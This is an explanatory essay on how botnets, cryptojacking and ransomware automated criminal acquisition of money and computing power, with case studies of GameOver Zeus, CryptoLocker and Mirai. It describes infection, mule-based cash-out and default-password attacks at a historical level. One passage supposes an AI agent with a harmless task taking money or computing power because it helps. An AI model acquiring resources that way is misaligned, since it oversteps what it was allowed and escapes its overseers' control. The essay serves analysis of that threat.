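# Botnets, cryptojacking and ransomware as automated resource acquisition before generative AI

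## What automated resource acquisition means and how to measure it

Automated resource acquisition is the use of programs to take money, computing power or access to computers without a person working on each victim. Criminals have done this for decades with programs that copy themselves across networks, large collections of hijacked machines, and software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Since 2025, some have used AI agents for parts of the work. These agents are language models that use tools to act, read the result and choose the next step.

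The technique is older than its criminal use. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The “worm” programs*, described software that looked for idle machines on a network and copied itself onto them, so that one computation could run on many computers. They used it for real work, including an animation system that used several machines. One copy malfunctioned: it loaded itself onto a computer, crashed, and kept searching for others. The researchers described "100 dead machines scattered about the building" in an account that the security specialist Dittrich later passed on to a mailing list.

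An AI that took resources might do little that is new. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, describes the ability to scale up by automation as a core cybercrime skill that was emerging well before generative AI, and reports little evidence that the new tools are making a significant difference to forum members. But forums give limited information about the most capable groups, and how much would be new also depends on what the older programs did on their own and what they left to people.

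### Worms, botnets, cryptojacking and ransomware

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, wrote that a worm runs independently and consumes its host's resources to maintain itself, whereas a virus inserts itself into a host. To get in, a worm needs an opening such as a weak password or a software flaw. Code that uses such a flaw to gain control of a computer is called an exploit.

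A botnet is a network of compromised devices that one operator controls, usually through a central server. Operators use botnets to send spam, knock websites offline with floods of traffic, and disguise where a connection comes from. They also rent botnets to others. *The Business of Botnets* (Schneier, 2010) relays an estimate by Dutch prosecutors that one accused operator made up to €100,000 a month from renting and selling a botnet for spam alone. The operator could keep selling parts of the botnet because they were easy to replace by infecting more PCs.

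Cryptojacking is the secret use of someone else's computer to earn cryptocurrency. According to Interpol, the victim usually clicks a link or visits an infected website, and a "coin miner" then uses the machine to perform the calculations that generate new coins. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for restoring them. The American cybersecurity agency CISA notes that attackers often threaten to sell or leak stolen data as well, which gives them leverage even over victims with good backups.

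"Worm" describes how a program spreads, "botnet" describes how an operator controls the infected machines, and "cryptojacking" and "ransomware" describe ways of making money from the infections. One piece of malware can fit all four terms.

### Three senses of "without humans"

People say of worms and of AI agents alike that they work "without humans". The phrase runs together three facts that can come apart.

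"Automated" most commonly means that nobody works on the individual victim. A 1996 report from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in TechTarget's *computer worm*, defined worms as programs that spread "with no human intervention after they are started". A worm that tries the same flaw on every address it can reach meets this definition, so an automated attack need not be sophisticated.

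Whether a person directs the steps is a separate question. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) takes its distinction between automation and autonomy from robotics. An automated robot repeats the same weld thousands of times, while an autonomous one adapts to situations its designers never programmed. In security, an older scanner crawls a website and flags whatever matches a known pattern, while an AI agent can pick out the promising parts of the site, write a test for them and interpret the results. Mayoral-Vilches defines six levels, from no tools to full autonomy, and judged in mid-2025 that no system had reached the highest.

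Part of the case for that judgement was that human involvement is easy to overlook. XBOW, an AI system that hunts for software flaws, had topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people who report such flaws. Its maker described it as needing no human input, yet the maker's security team reviewed the reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches counts anyone who can veto an action as a working part of the system. That seems too strict for crime, since an operator who could switch off a worm but never looks at it adds nothing to what it acquires. A more useful measure is what a person had to approve and how often. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers a scale for this. At one level, the machine prepares each action and waits for a person's approval. At full autonomy, people learn of the action afterwards or not at all.

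Choosing the aim of a theft is separate from choosing its steps. If a criminal orders a theft and an agent chooses every step, the criminal still chose the theft. The runaway program from the early network experiments seems close to the reverse, because its steps were fixed and yet it disabled machines that nobody meant to disable. But that was a bug, and the program gained nothing by it. The harder case is an agent with a harmless task that takes money or computing power because having them helps with the task. AI companies have set thresholds for autonomous replication because of worries like this. Cybercrime before generative AI provides little evidence about such cases, because people chose the aim.

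### Why a targeted victim must yield more

Automation matters to thieves because of what it does to costs. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to explain why most internet users come to no harm even though they neglect basic precautions. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divided attacks by how their cost grows. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then

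- in a scalable attack, C(2N) < 2C(N): twice the victims cost less than twice as much;
- in a non-scalable, or targeted, attack, C(2N) = 2C(N): every further victim takes the same effort again.

In both cases, the reward is N × Y × V, where Y is the yield (the share of attacks that succeed) and V is the average value taken from each success. Doubling N therefore doubles the reward and more than doubles a scalable attacker's profit. "In that case, you attack everyone as often as possible," Herley told the workshop where the paper appeared, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

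Herley compares a scalable attacker, Carl, with a targeted one, Klara, using figures from a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If Carl only broke even, he spent $2,800 on the campaign. At the minimum wage, the same money would pay for Klara to spend one hour on each of 386 people. Carl's reach is about 900,000 times hers, so to match his reward, her advantage in yield multiplied by her advantage in value must also be about 900,000.

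Klara cannot match Carl through a higher success rate alone. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over their details) succeeded 16% of the time and personalised ones 72%, a 4.5-fold gain. Even with that gain, given the spam campaign's gap in reach, Klara would need roughly 200,000 times as much money from each success as Carl gets. So she has to find and target people with far more to take. Wealth is concentrated enough to help her, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average.

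The harder part is identifying which targets are worth attacking. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing a dog's name may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

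An attack on millions of people is conspicuous, so it alerts defenders and attracts imitators, who drive down the price of whatever the attack produces. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites a market rate of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or less than 20 cents a machine. The owners of a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned $2.7 million from it.

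Herley also concluded that Carl could not afford to personalise. On the spam campaign's figures, even a 4.5-fold improvement in yield would justify spending only two or three thousandths of a cent more per message, which is too little to pay for any human attention. Language models put this conclusion in doubt. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, remark that it might no longer hold, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) argues that generative models weaken the old trade-off between the volume of attacks and their quality.

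In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) ran language models over half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a standard research collection, to test how well a thief could find valuable secrets in a victim's files. A conventional scanning tool found about 300 passwords, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found more than 600, with fewer than 5% wrong. The conventional scan cost $1.50, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, though model prices have fallen since. With language models, a thief could have each victim's files examined without paying people by the hour, but still had to pay for the models.

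### Counting hours and income

Two lines of arithmetic make very different crimes comparable:

Human hours = building + upkeep + (hours per victim × victims)

Income = victims × share who pay × payment

Carlini and colleagues use a similar model, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Here it helps to count labour separately from money, because the remaining human work is what is in dispute. Bills for servers or an AI service are subtracted from income.

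Outsiders tend to forget upkeep, the daily human work that an operation can depend on even when its program infects machines unattended. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who run "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee, and read years of posts on criminal forums. Most of their interviewees' time went on tedious support work: renting and configuring servers, moving when a hosting company threw them out, and answering customers who could not get a payment through. The researchers found that the boredom of this work leads people to burn out and services to close. Botnet operators also have to replace the machines they lose.

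"Payment" also means something different for each crime. For ransomware it is the ransom. For cryptojacking it is the value of the coins mined, and every working machine produces some. For theft from bank accounts it is what remains after cash-out, the process of turning stolen access or funds into money the criminal can safely spend. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* stresses how much cash-out can limit theft. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules" to receive the money and send it on by an irreversible route, and each mule is good for only one or two uses. Recruiting mules therefore does not scale the way stealing passwords does.

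An invented example shows how the terms trade off against each other. A worm takes 2,000 hours to build and infects 100,000 machines with no further work, which is 0.02 hours, or 1.2 minutes, of labour per victim. A crew of intruders spends 300 hours on each of 20 firms, or 6,000 hours in all. At $50 an hour, the worm's labour costs $100,000 and the crew's costs $300,000. If one in a hundred of the worm's victims pays, a payment of $100 each covers its labour. If five of the 20 firms pay, the crew needs $60,000 from each to break even.

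| | Worm | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 100,000 | 20 |
| Human hours | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Hours per victim | 0.02 | 300 |
| Victims who pay | 1,000 | 5 |
| Payment needed to cover labour | $100 | $60,000 |

Doubling the number of victims halves the worm's labour per victim to 0.6 minutes, while the crew has to work 12,000 hours. Upkeep adds fairly little. Someone who minds the worm for 20 hours a week over 50 weeks adds 1,000 hours, which at the original number of victims raises the labour per victim from 1.2 minutes to 1.8. Work on each victim ruins the worm's economics. Ten minutes spent on every infected machine would come to nearly 17,000 hours, more than eight times the labour of building the worm. Ten minutes spent only on the thousand who pay comes to 167 hours, so the total labour depends heavily on the stage of the crime at which people have to work.

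An AI agent could cut the hours spent on building, which would help Carl. Or it could cut the 300 hours the crew spends on each firm, which would let Klara attack many more people and settle for less from each.

Four questions follow from this arithmetic, for a botnet of 2011 as much as for an AI agent of 2026. The first is how it spread, which determines the number of victims and most of the work on each. The second is what human work it needed, and whether that work was done by the program's author, a hired worker, or an affiliate (an attacker who uses a ransomware group's tools and shares the ransom with the group). The third is what it earned. The criminals' income has to be kept separate from the damage to victims, which is often far larger and which press reports tend to quote. Many of the income figures are also estimates by police or prosecutors with a case to make. The fourth is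 what stopped it, whether arrests, a repair to the flaw, the seizure of its servers, a mistake by its authors, or a fall in the price of what it stole.

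## GameOver Zeus, a botnet that emptied bank accounts

GameOver Zeus was a botnet that criminals ran from September 2011 to May 2014, mainly to steal from company bank accounts. The FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million. Getting the money out took much more work than infecting computers. In the botnet's last year, the group added ransomware, which largely avoided that work.

GameOver Zeus descended from Zeus, a kit for stealing passwords that a programmer known as Slavik wrote in about 2005 and sold to other criminals. *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015), a study for the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, identifies Slavik as Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian whom US prosecutors charged in 2014. Zeus gained hundreds of users through sales and piracy, but from 2009 Slavik worked most closely with one group of bank thieves. In 2010 he announced that he would stop supporting the kit, but the group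 kept a private version and turned it into GameOver Zeus in 2011.

GameOver Zeus spread through spam and a ready-made exploit kit, both provided by outside suppliers, rather than by copying itself as a worm does. Most infections probably began when somebody opened an attachment or followed a link.

### Orders passed from machine to machine

Seizing an ordinary botnet's central server cuts off its operator. In GameOver Zeus, infected computers instead got their orders from one another and sent stolen logins back by the same route, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2014 takedown announcement, *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. Each computer knew the addresses of some of the others, so losing any one of them made little difference. Joining the network did not give someone control of it, because changing the malware's settings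 required a secret cryptographic key, and Slavik was the person who used it.

Only the botnet's communications were decentralised. Relays behind the infected machines hid the group's real servers. The group ran up to 27 separate botnets over the one network, each with its own server, though a few were for testing or were hardly used. If the group lost its servers' internet addresses, its hosting company supplied new ones within a few business days. When security researchers attacked the network, the programmers used a diagnostic version of the malware to see what the researchers were doing, then changed the malware so that the same attack would not work again.

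The botnet ran for nearly three years with only minor interruptions. Sandee estimates that about 200,000 infections were active at any moment. The U.S. Department of Justice relayed a larger estimate of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers. Sandee's figure may be lower partly because a count of active machines misses those that are switched off.

### A person at the other end

Zeus could record what people typed, but its main strength was altering web pages after they reached the victim's browser and before the browser displayed them. Criminals called these alterations "webinjects". On a bank's page, the victim saw the real address and a secure connection, along with perhaps one extra box asking for a security code.

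Most of the banks required more than a password before they released a payment, so the malware showed the victim a "Please wait" message while a member of the group logged in to the account. The operator checked that the account held enough money and then set up a transfer. If the bank asked for a code, the operator displayed the same request on the victim's screen and passed the answer to the bank. Some companies required a second employee to approve payments, and in those cases on-screen messages prompted the victim to call that colleague over to the infected computer. In some large thefts, the group then flooded the bank's website with traffic to keep the victim from logging in and to distract the bank.

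Some Zeus webinjects could enter and authorise transfers without an operator. But GameOver Zeus's default attack, which accounted for most of the large thefts, used one. Sandee does not say why, but banks' systems varied, international transfers were complicated, and an operator could answer questions that the malware wasn't programmed to handle.

The group called itself the "business club" and had more than 50 members. Slavik and one other person led it. A support crew kept the botnets running, a specialist wrote webinjects, and others recruited money mules. The operators who carried out the thefts worked alone or in small teams. New members typically paid a fee and shared their profits, and gained privileges as the core team came to trust them. Sandee suggests that the group may have had no true hierarchy and been more a network of suppliers and customers, unlike later ransomware groups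 that paid salaries.

If 50 people had worked full time for all 33 months, they would have put in about 275,000 hours, and losses of $100 million would come to roughly $360 an hour. This estimate is crude. Some members also used other malware, so the real hours may have been fewer, but the group also kept less than its victims lost, because mules took commissions and it paid suppliers.

### Why mules limit the income

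Thieves need mules because banks reverse fraudulent transfers, and many mules believe they have found a genuine job that they can do from home.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits what bank thieves earn. They started from Regulation E, a US rule that caps a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers at $50, and most banks refund the full loss. If anyone with a password could easily make transfers that nobody could trace or reverse, a dishonest customer could move her own money to another account she controls, blame a thief and collect a refund. Banks that promise refunds must therefore be able to undo any transfer that a password alone can start.

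Florêncio and Herley give an example in which a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 and forwards $8,100 through a money-transfer service such as Western Union. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule, who has already sent most of it away.

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
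| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule, who loses exactly what the thief gains. If the mule cannot pay, one of the banks takes the loss.

If this is right, stolen passwords should be cheap and mules scarce. Florêncio and Herley collected evidence that points that way. Sellers advertised logins to accounts holding $10 million for $500. The network equipment maker Cisco suggested that stolen logins might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to one. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. One botnet, Torpig, was capturing bank logins at a rate of about 300,000 a year, and using them all would have taken about as many mules.

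Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that the advertisements are the weakest part of this evidence, because nobody had seen the sales go through. GameOver Zeus is a better test because investigators later saw the operation from the inside.

The group behind GameOver Zeus had access to hundreds of thousands of computers but committed bank fraud on only a small percentage of them. It put a lot of effort into finding places to send the money, as had the earlier group from which it grew. A U.S. Department of Justice court filing alleges that one member of the earlier group coordinated the exchange of stolen logins and money mules and received an alert whenever the group got into a new account.

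Stealing $100 million at just under $10,000 a mule would take more than 10,000 mules, or over 300 new ones every month. The group used ordinary mules, but it also had associates open company accounts that could receive hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars at a time. Many belonged to supposed trading and shipping firms in Suifenhe and Raohe, on China's border with Russia. Suifenhe was promoting trade with Russia, which probably made it easier to open accounts there, although American companies had little reason to buy from the region. The accounts were expensive to prepare, and a leak could get one blacklisted before the group used it. Members planned each use in detail once they had access to a rich victim. *Gameover Zeus*, a conference presentation by Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), reports that the largest loss was $6.9 million, which would have taken about 700 ordinary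 mules to move.

The case counts more heavily against another of Florêncio and Herley's conclusions, that stealing passwords is a terrible business. They drew that conclusion only about American consumers. Regulation E does not protect businesses, and they estimated that thieves could take $125 million a year from small firms, assuming that 1% of 1.25 million firms lost $10,000 each. By the FBI's figure, GameOver Zeus alone caused losses of about $36 million a year, which was possible because a trading company's account could hold far more than $10,000.

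When the victim is a company, the mule does not always bear the loss. The bank need not refund the company, and a sham trading firm used as a mule has no savings to recover. Banks could still limit losses by reversing transfers quickly. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American organisations that Krebs documented in 2010 and 2011. The thieves moved or tried to move about $5 million, and the banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of it.

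### CryptoLocker, or letting the victim make the payment

CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013. It encrypted the documents and images on a computer and demanded a few hundred dollars for the key. The criminals' server created a separate key for each victim and kept the part that could unlock the files, so victims could not recover them on their own. Fox-IT's *CryptoLocker ransomware intelligence report* (2014) describes it as part of a wider change among bank-fraud groups. By the end of 2013, some of them, including this one, were moving to crimes that carried less risk for them, such as ransomware, click fraud and cryptocurrency mining.

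CryptoLocker also removed the need for mules. Victims paid in bitcoin or with a voucher, mostly MoneyPak, a prepaid code sold in American shops. In Florêncio and Herley's terms, the victim did the mule's job by choosing to make a payment that no bank could reverse. The criminals also no longer needed someone at a screen to pass on a bank's questions. They soon began to create a new bitcoin address for each infection, which let them tell victims' payments apart.

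The criminals still had to turn their bitcoins into ordinary money. In *Behind Closed Doors*, Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2016) traced the early ransoms to Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed users' coins together to obscure where they came from. Later the criminals sent the ransoms straight to BTC-e, an exchange where people could sell bitcoins for dollars, euros or roubles.

Ransomware interfered with the older business of bank theft because a ransom note reveals the infection, and the theft depended on victims not noticing it. Only a handful of the botnets installed CryptoLocker, mostly in English-speaking countries because the program existed only in English. Fox-IT says CryptoLocker spread only through GameOver Zeus, but the Justice Department and Liao and colleagues also describe infected email attachments.

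Fox-IT counted 545,146 CryptoLocker infections between September 2013 and May 2014, more than 155,000 of them in October. About 7,000 victims, or 1.3%, paid a total of around $3 million. That is about $420 per paying victim and $5.50 per infected machine, when the market price of an infected machine had been under 20 cents. Bank fraud still brought in much more. CryptoLocker earned about $330,000 a month, while losses from GameOver Zeus averaged about $3 million. Most of the harm from CryptoLocker earned the criminals nothing, because nearly 99% of victims did not pay, and many of them presumably lost their files.

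### Why the income estimates differ so much

Published figures for CryptoLocker's income range from about $310,000 to $27 million.

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Bitcoin ransoms to one group of addresses, September 2013 to January 2014 | $310,472 |
| Fox-IT | Bitcoin and vouchers, nine months | about $3 million |
| "One estimate" in the Justice Department's announcement | First two months | more than $27 million |

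Liao and colleagues began with two bitcoin addresses posted on Reddit. Bitcoin's record of transactions is public, and when a single payment draws on several addresses, one owner usually controls them all. The researchers followed these links from one of the two addresses to a group of 968 that included the other. They counted only the payments that matched CryptoLocker's ransom demand at the time, such as about two bitcoins in September and October, and found 795, totalling 1,128 bitcoins.

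They present this as a lower bound because bitcoin's records don't include vouchers, which most Americans who paid used. In one count in late October 2013, the United States had 70% of the infections. The criminals may also have used addresses outside the group of 968. Without the filters for amount and date, the total rises to 1,541 bitcoins, worth about $539,000. The dollar value also depends on the price of bitcoin, which rose from $120 in September 2013 to more than $1,300 in late November. Ransoms worth a few hundred thousand dollars when victims paid them would have been worth nearly $1.2 million if the criminals had kept them until 29 November.

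But none of these adjustments brings the total near $27 million. *CryptoLocker Ransomware Likely Grabbed Millions of Dollars* (Lemos, 2013) puts the ransom at about $300. At that price, 90,000 people would have had to pay in two months, or one in six of everyone Fox-IT counted over nine months. The Justice Department did not explain how the $27 million figure was calculated. Liao and colleagues' data show one way an estimate could easily be too high. A single BTC-e address collected ransoms from about a third of the group's addresses, but it had received 5,333 bitcoins in all, nearly five times the total ransoms the researchers identified. Counting all of those bitcoins as ransom would probably include a lot of unrelated money.

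Fox-IT's figure is the most convincing of the three. It includes vouchers, and its count of 1,407 bitcoins over nine months is close to what Liao and colleagues independently found for the first five of those months.

### Operation Tovar

Microsoft took legal action against GameOver Zeus in the spring of 2012. According to Sandee, the action did not harm the botnet, but it made so much of the researchers' evidence public that many members of the group changed their online identities.

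The operation that succeeded, which its participants called Operation Tovar, began on 30 May 2014. CrowdStrike, a security company that took part, describes months of technical analysis, investigation and legal drafting beforehand. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security organisation that helped, lists the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol among the partners.

Because there was no central server to seize, the investigators had to take over the network itself and replace the criminals' servers with their own. They needed a court's permission to do this to other people's computers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Second Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2014) allowed the government to run substitute servers and record the addresses of infected machines that contacted them, but not to collect the content of any communication. The companies that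 manage internet domains had to redirect the names that GameOver Zeus used to the substitute servers, including names that nobody had registered yet. They also had to make CryptoLocker's names unreachable. For Russian domains, the court at first ordered internet providers to block them, and later ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's system of names, helped to arrange the blocking. The work went on long after the announcement, and in July, September and November the court renewed its permission to record addresses.

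Police from 11 countries besides the United States took part, along with Europol's cybercrime centre. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) said the criminals' infrastructure was in half a dozen countries, so an American order could not have reached all of it. Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike provided the main technical help. More than a dozen other companies and groups, including Microsoft and Symantec, assisted in other ways, such as by helping victims remove the malware.

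About five weeks later, Krebs on Security (2014) reported new spam that appeared to be an attempt to revive the botnet. The new version had no peer-to-peer network and soon disappeared. Sandee thinks the original author probably gave the code away as a distraction. In August, Fox-IT and the security company FireEye opened a free service that gave CryptoLocker's victims their decryption keys.

Bogachev was still at large in July 2015, when Sandee's study appeared, despite a US reward of $3 million for information leading to his capture. Some of the botnets had searched infected computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for government secrets, and Sandee speculates that this may have earned Bogachev protection in Russia. Ransomware also continued after CryptoLocker. The free service could not unlock some people's files because a different program, such as CryptoWall or TorrentLocker, had encrypted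 them.

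## Mirai, a botnet built from cameras and routers

Mirai was a botnet that three young Americans built in 2016, mostly from security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. They used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flooded websites and game servers with so much traffic that they stopped working. GameOver Zeus usually needed a victim to open an attachment and an operator to carry out the theft, but Mirai could take over a device without either. Its makers seem to have earned much less than those behind GameOver Zeus, though, and they did most of their work after the infections.

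### Guessing factory-set passwords

Many household devices leave the factory with the same username and password on every unit, and many owners never change them. A device infected with Mirai contacted internet addresses more or less at random, looking for machines that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten combinations from a built-in list of 62. If one worked, the device sent the address and login to the operators' server. Another program then logged in, identified the hardware and installed the matching version of Mirai, and the newly infected device joined the search.

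The operators therefore did no work on any particular device. A password that opened one camera opened every other camera of that model with unchanged settings, and a wrong guess used almost no resources. Infected devices searched for new victims, so the capacity to find them grew with the botnet. In Herley's terms, the attack was about as scalable as an attack can be. It was slightly less self-sufficient than a pure worm because the operators' server, not the infected devices, installed the malware.

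Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be infected again if its password hadn't been changed. Owners had little reason to restart their devices, because cameras and routers rarely show signs of infection and people tend to notice only when their internet connection gets worse.

### How large it grew

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed the botnet for seven months. Their main instrument was a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses whose incoming traffic they monitored without replying. Mirai's messages were easy to recognise because the program put the address it was contacting into a field that normally holds a random number. Chance would have produced about 86 such messages in the whole dataset, but the researchers found 116.2 billion.

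These came from 55.4 million addresses, but internet providers often give a household a new address, so the researchers instead counted the devices searching at the start of each hour. They also scanned the internet to identify infected equipment, set up decoy devices to collect copies of the malware, and used records of domain-name lookups to tell different operators apart. One of their programs imitated an infected device and recorded the operators' commands.

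| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| First 10 minutes, 1 August 2016 | 11,000 |
| First 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

At first the botnet doubled in size about every 75 minutes, more slowly than two earlier worms, Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (nine minutes). The researchers suggest that the devices may have been too weak to search quickly for new targets, that guessing passwords often failed, or that the server installing the malware could not keep up.

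Mirai reached its usually quoted peak of 600,000 infected devices two months after one of its authors published the code. Other criminals had by then added a way to exploit a flaw in home routers, so the peak does not measure what the original authors controlled. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had many of the vulnerable routers, could update them remotely, and the number of infections soon fell. Some other networks also seem to have acted. Telefónica Colombia, for example, had 98.5% fewer infected devices in February than in September.

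Antonakakis and colleagues could identify less than a third of the devices that answered their scans. Most of those were cameras, video recorders and routers, from manufacturers such as Dahua, Huawei and ZTE. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections in September. Earlier worms had mostly infected machines in the United States, which criminals pay more for.

### What a camera is good for

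A hijacked camera is less useful to an attacker than a hijacked PC. It has no bank login to steal, no documents worth a ransom, and too little memory and processing power to be much use for mining cryptocurrency or running a large AI model. Most of Mirai's devices sent fewer than 250 bytes of traffic a second when searching for new devices to infect, while Slammer, a worm that spread between database servers, sent 1.5 megabytes, about 6,000 times as much. The figure for Mirai is an underestimate, because the devices may have stopped searching to guess passwords or carry out attacks.

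A camera has an internet connection, and a DDoS attack needs little else. In September 2016, Mirai attacked the website of Brian Krebs, the journalist who had interviewed money mules, with 623 gigabits of traffic a second. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that the attack used more than 175,000 devices. Each device therefore sent at most 3.6 megabits a second on average, roughly the traffic of one video stream, which is what a security camera is made to send. The devices did not have to share data or wait for one another, so it hardly mattered how weak any one of them was.

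Mirai was large enough that its operators rarely needed to multiply their traffic by bouncing requests off other people's servers, as attack-for-hire services often do. By one estimate, which Antonakakis and colleagues cite, 74% of those services' attacks used this method, compared with only 2.8% of Mirai's.

Krebs's site was offline for days. Akamai, which had protected it for free, withdrew because the attack was causing problems for paying customers, and Google took over. Later attacks by people using the published code did more widespread harm. On 21 October 2016, one botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and many other sites, and people could not reach those sites for much of the day. The same botnet was also attacking PlayStation, Xbox and other gaming services around the same time, so Antonakakis and colleagues think the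 attacker was probably after gaming companies and hit everyone else by accident. In November, another operator's failed attempt to take over routers cut off almost a million Deutsche Telekom customers.

### What the authors earned

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017. Jha and White ran ProTraf Solutions, a company that sold protection against DDoS attacks. According to KrebsOnSecurity, they attacked organisations and then either demanded money to stop or offered to sell them a defence.

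According to the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2017) with Jha over Mirai, the three attacked business rivals and people they held grudges against, rented the botnet to other criminals, and used it for extortion. In August 2016, Jha contacted an American company during an attack and demanded payment to end it. The attack on Krebs's site was apparently a rental. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports that Jha told a friend a customer had paid to use tens of thousands of the infected devices for it.

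The agreement doesn't give a figure for income from the rentals and extortion. It lists victims' losses as "at least $5,000", which is a legal threshold and gives very little indication of the real cost.

Jha and Norman ran a second, better-documented botnet from December 2016 to February 2017. It had more than 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States and many of them home routers. They rented it to criminals for click fraud, in which devices load advertising pages so that advertisers pay for visitors who do not exist. The traffic slowed some device owners' internet connections.

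Even here the court papers disagree about the income:

- Norman's *Plea Agreement* (2017) gives about 100 bitcoins, worth over $90,000 on 29 January 2017.
- Jha's *Plea Agreement* (2017) for the same scheme gives about 100 bitcoins, worth over $180,000.
- The Justice Department (2017), in its charge against Jha, gives about 200 bitcoins, worth over $180,000.

The first and third imply the same price, about $900 a bitcoin. The second implies twice that, so it probably contains a mistake, but it is unclear from the papers whether the true total was 100 or 200 bitcoins. If the botnet had 100,000 devices, it earned between 90 cents and $1.80 per device, compared with about $5.50 per infected computer for CryptoLocker. Norman's share was over $30,000, equivalent to about $85 an hour for two months of full-time work.

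The harm was much larger than these sums, though no single figure measures it. A court ordered Jha to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University, about 50 to 95 times what the click-fraud botnet earned, according to the Justice Department's *Computer Hacker Who Launched Attacks On Rutgers University Ordered To Pay $8.6m* (2018). But the attacks on Rutgers began in November 2014, long before Mirai existed, so other tools caused much of that damage. For the two botnets, the court in Alaska ordered $127,000 in restitution. It spared the three prison because they had helped the FBI with other investigations, work that prosecutors estimated at well over 1,000 hours.

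### The work that remained

If Mirai's three authors had worked on it full time from July to September 2016, they would have put in about 1,560 hours. Spread over 300,000 devices, that is about 19 seconds of human effort per device.

According to Jha's plea agreement, he wrote code and ran some of the servers on his own hardware at his family's home. He advertised the botnet on criminal forums under false names and negotiated with prospective customers. He also feuded with rival operators, in part by sending false complaints to the companies that hosted their servers. In the click-fraud scheme, he and Norman dealt with customers and made sure that the devices did what those customers had paid for. Norman also looked for unreported software flaws and exploited at least four of them.

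Most of this work depended on how many customers Mirai's authors had, how long they wanted to stay in business, and how often a hosting company or rival caused trouble. Hardly any of it depended on the number of infected devices. They could add 100,000 cameras without doing anything, but each new customer was another person to negotiate with.

The booter operators Collier and colleagues studied also spent most of their time on customers and servers. They had to avoid the police and, in many cases, enforce their own rules on how customers used the service. Collier and colleagues compare the job to low-level drug dealing, which pays badly and attracts people who hope to move up.

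They also connect this drudgery to the growth of cybercrime. Someone who wants to attack a website no longer has to build a botnet, because they can pay a specialist supplier to do it and handle the maintenance. Collier and colleagues argue that accounts of these markets have seldom noticed how much routine administration the suppliers do.

So the claim that such crimes take little human effort is true of acquiring the devices but misleading about earning money from them. Mirai's creators had acquired a resource that was useful mainly to other people. A thief who could use the stolen capacity directly, without customers, would avoid much of the work of making money from it.

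Some evidence suggests that extra technical work also did little to make a botnet larger. After the code became public, one group of operators kept adding new passwords to its version but ranked only 19th of 33 groups by the number of domain lookups its devices made, a rough sign of a botnet's size. The group with the most lookups seems to have left the code unchanged. Both rankings come from one American internet provider's data, so they may not hold elsewhere.

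Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A "sophisticated attack"?* that almost every cybercrime gets described as sophisticated, even when it is run-of-the-mill. In the Mirai case, the plea agreements increased the seriousness of the offence for "sophisticated means", while Antonakakis and colleagues called the password guessing unsophisticated. Both descriptions are partly right, because guessing factory passwords took little skill, but finding flaws that the manufacturers did not know about took more.

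### Copies of the code

Jha published Mirai's source code at the end of September 2016 so that he would have an innocent explanation if the police found it on his computer, since anyone might then have a copy. The release ended its creators' involvement with the original botnet and removed most of the work of building another.

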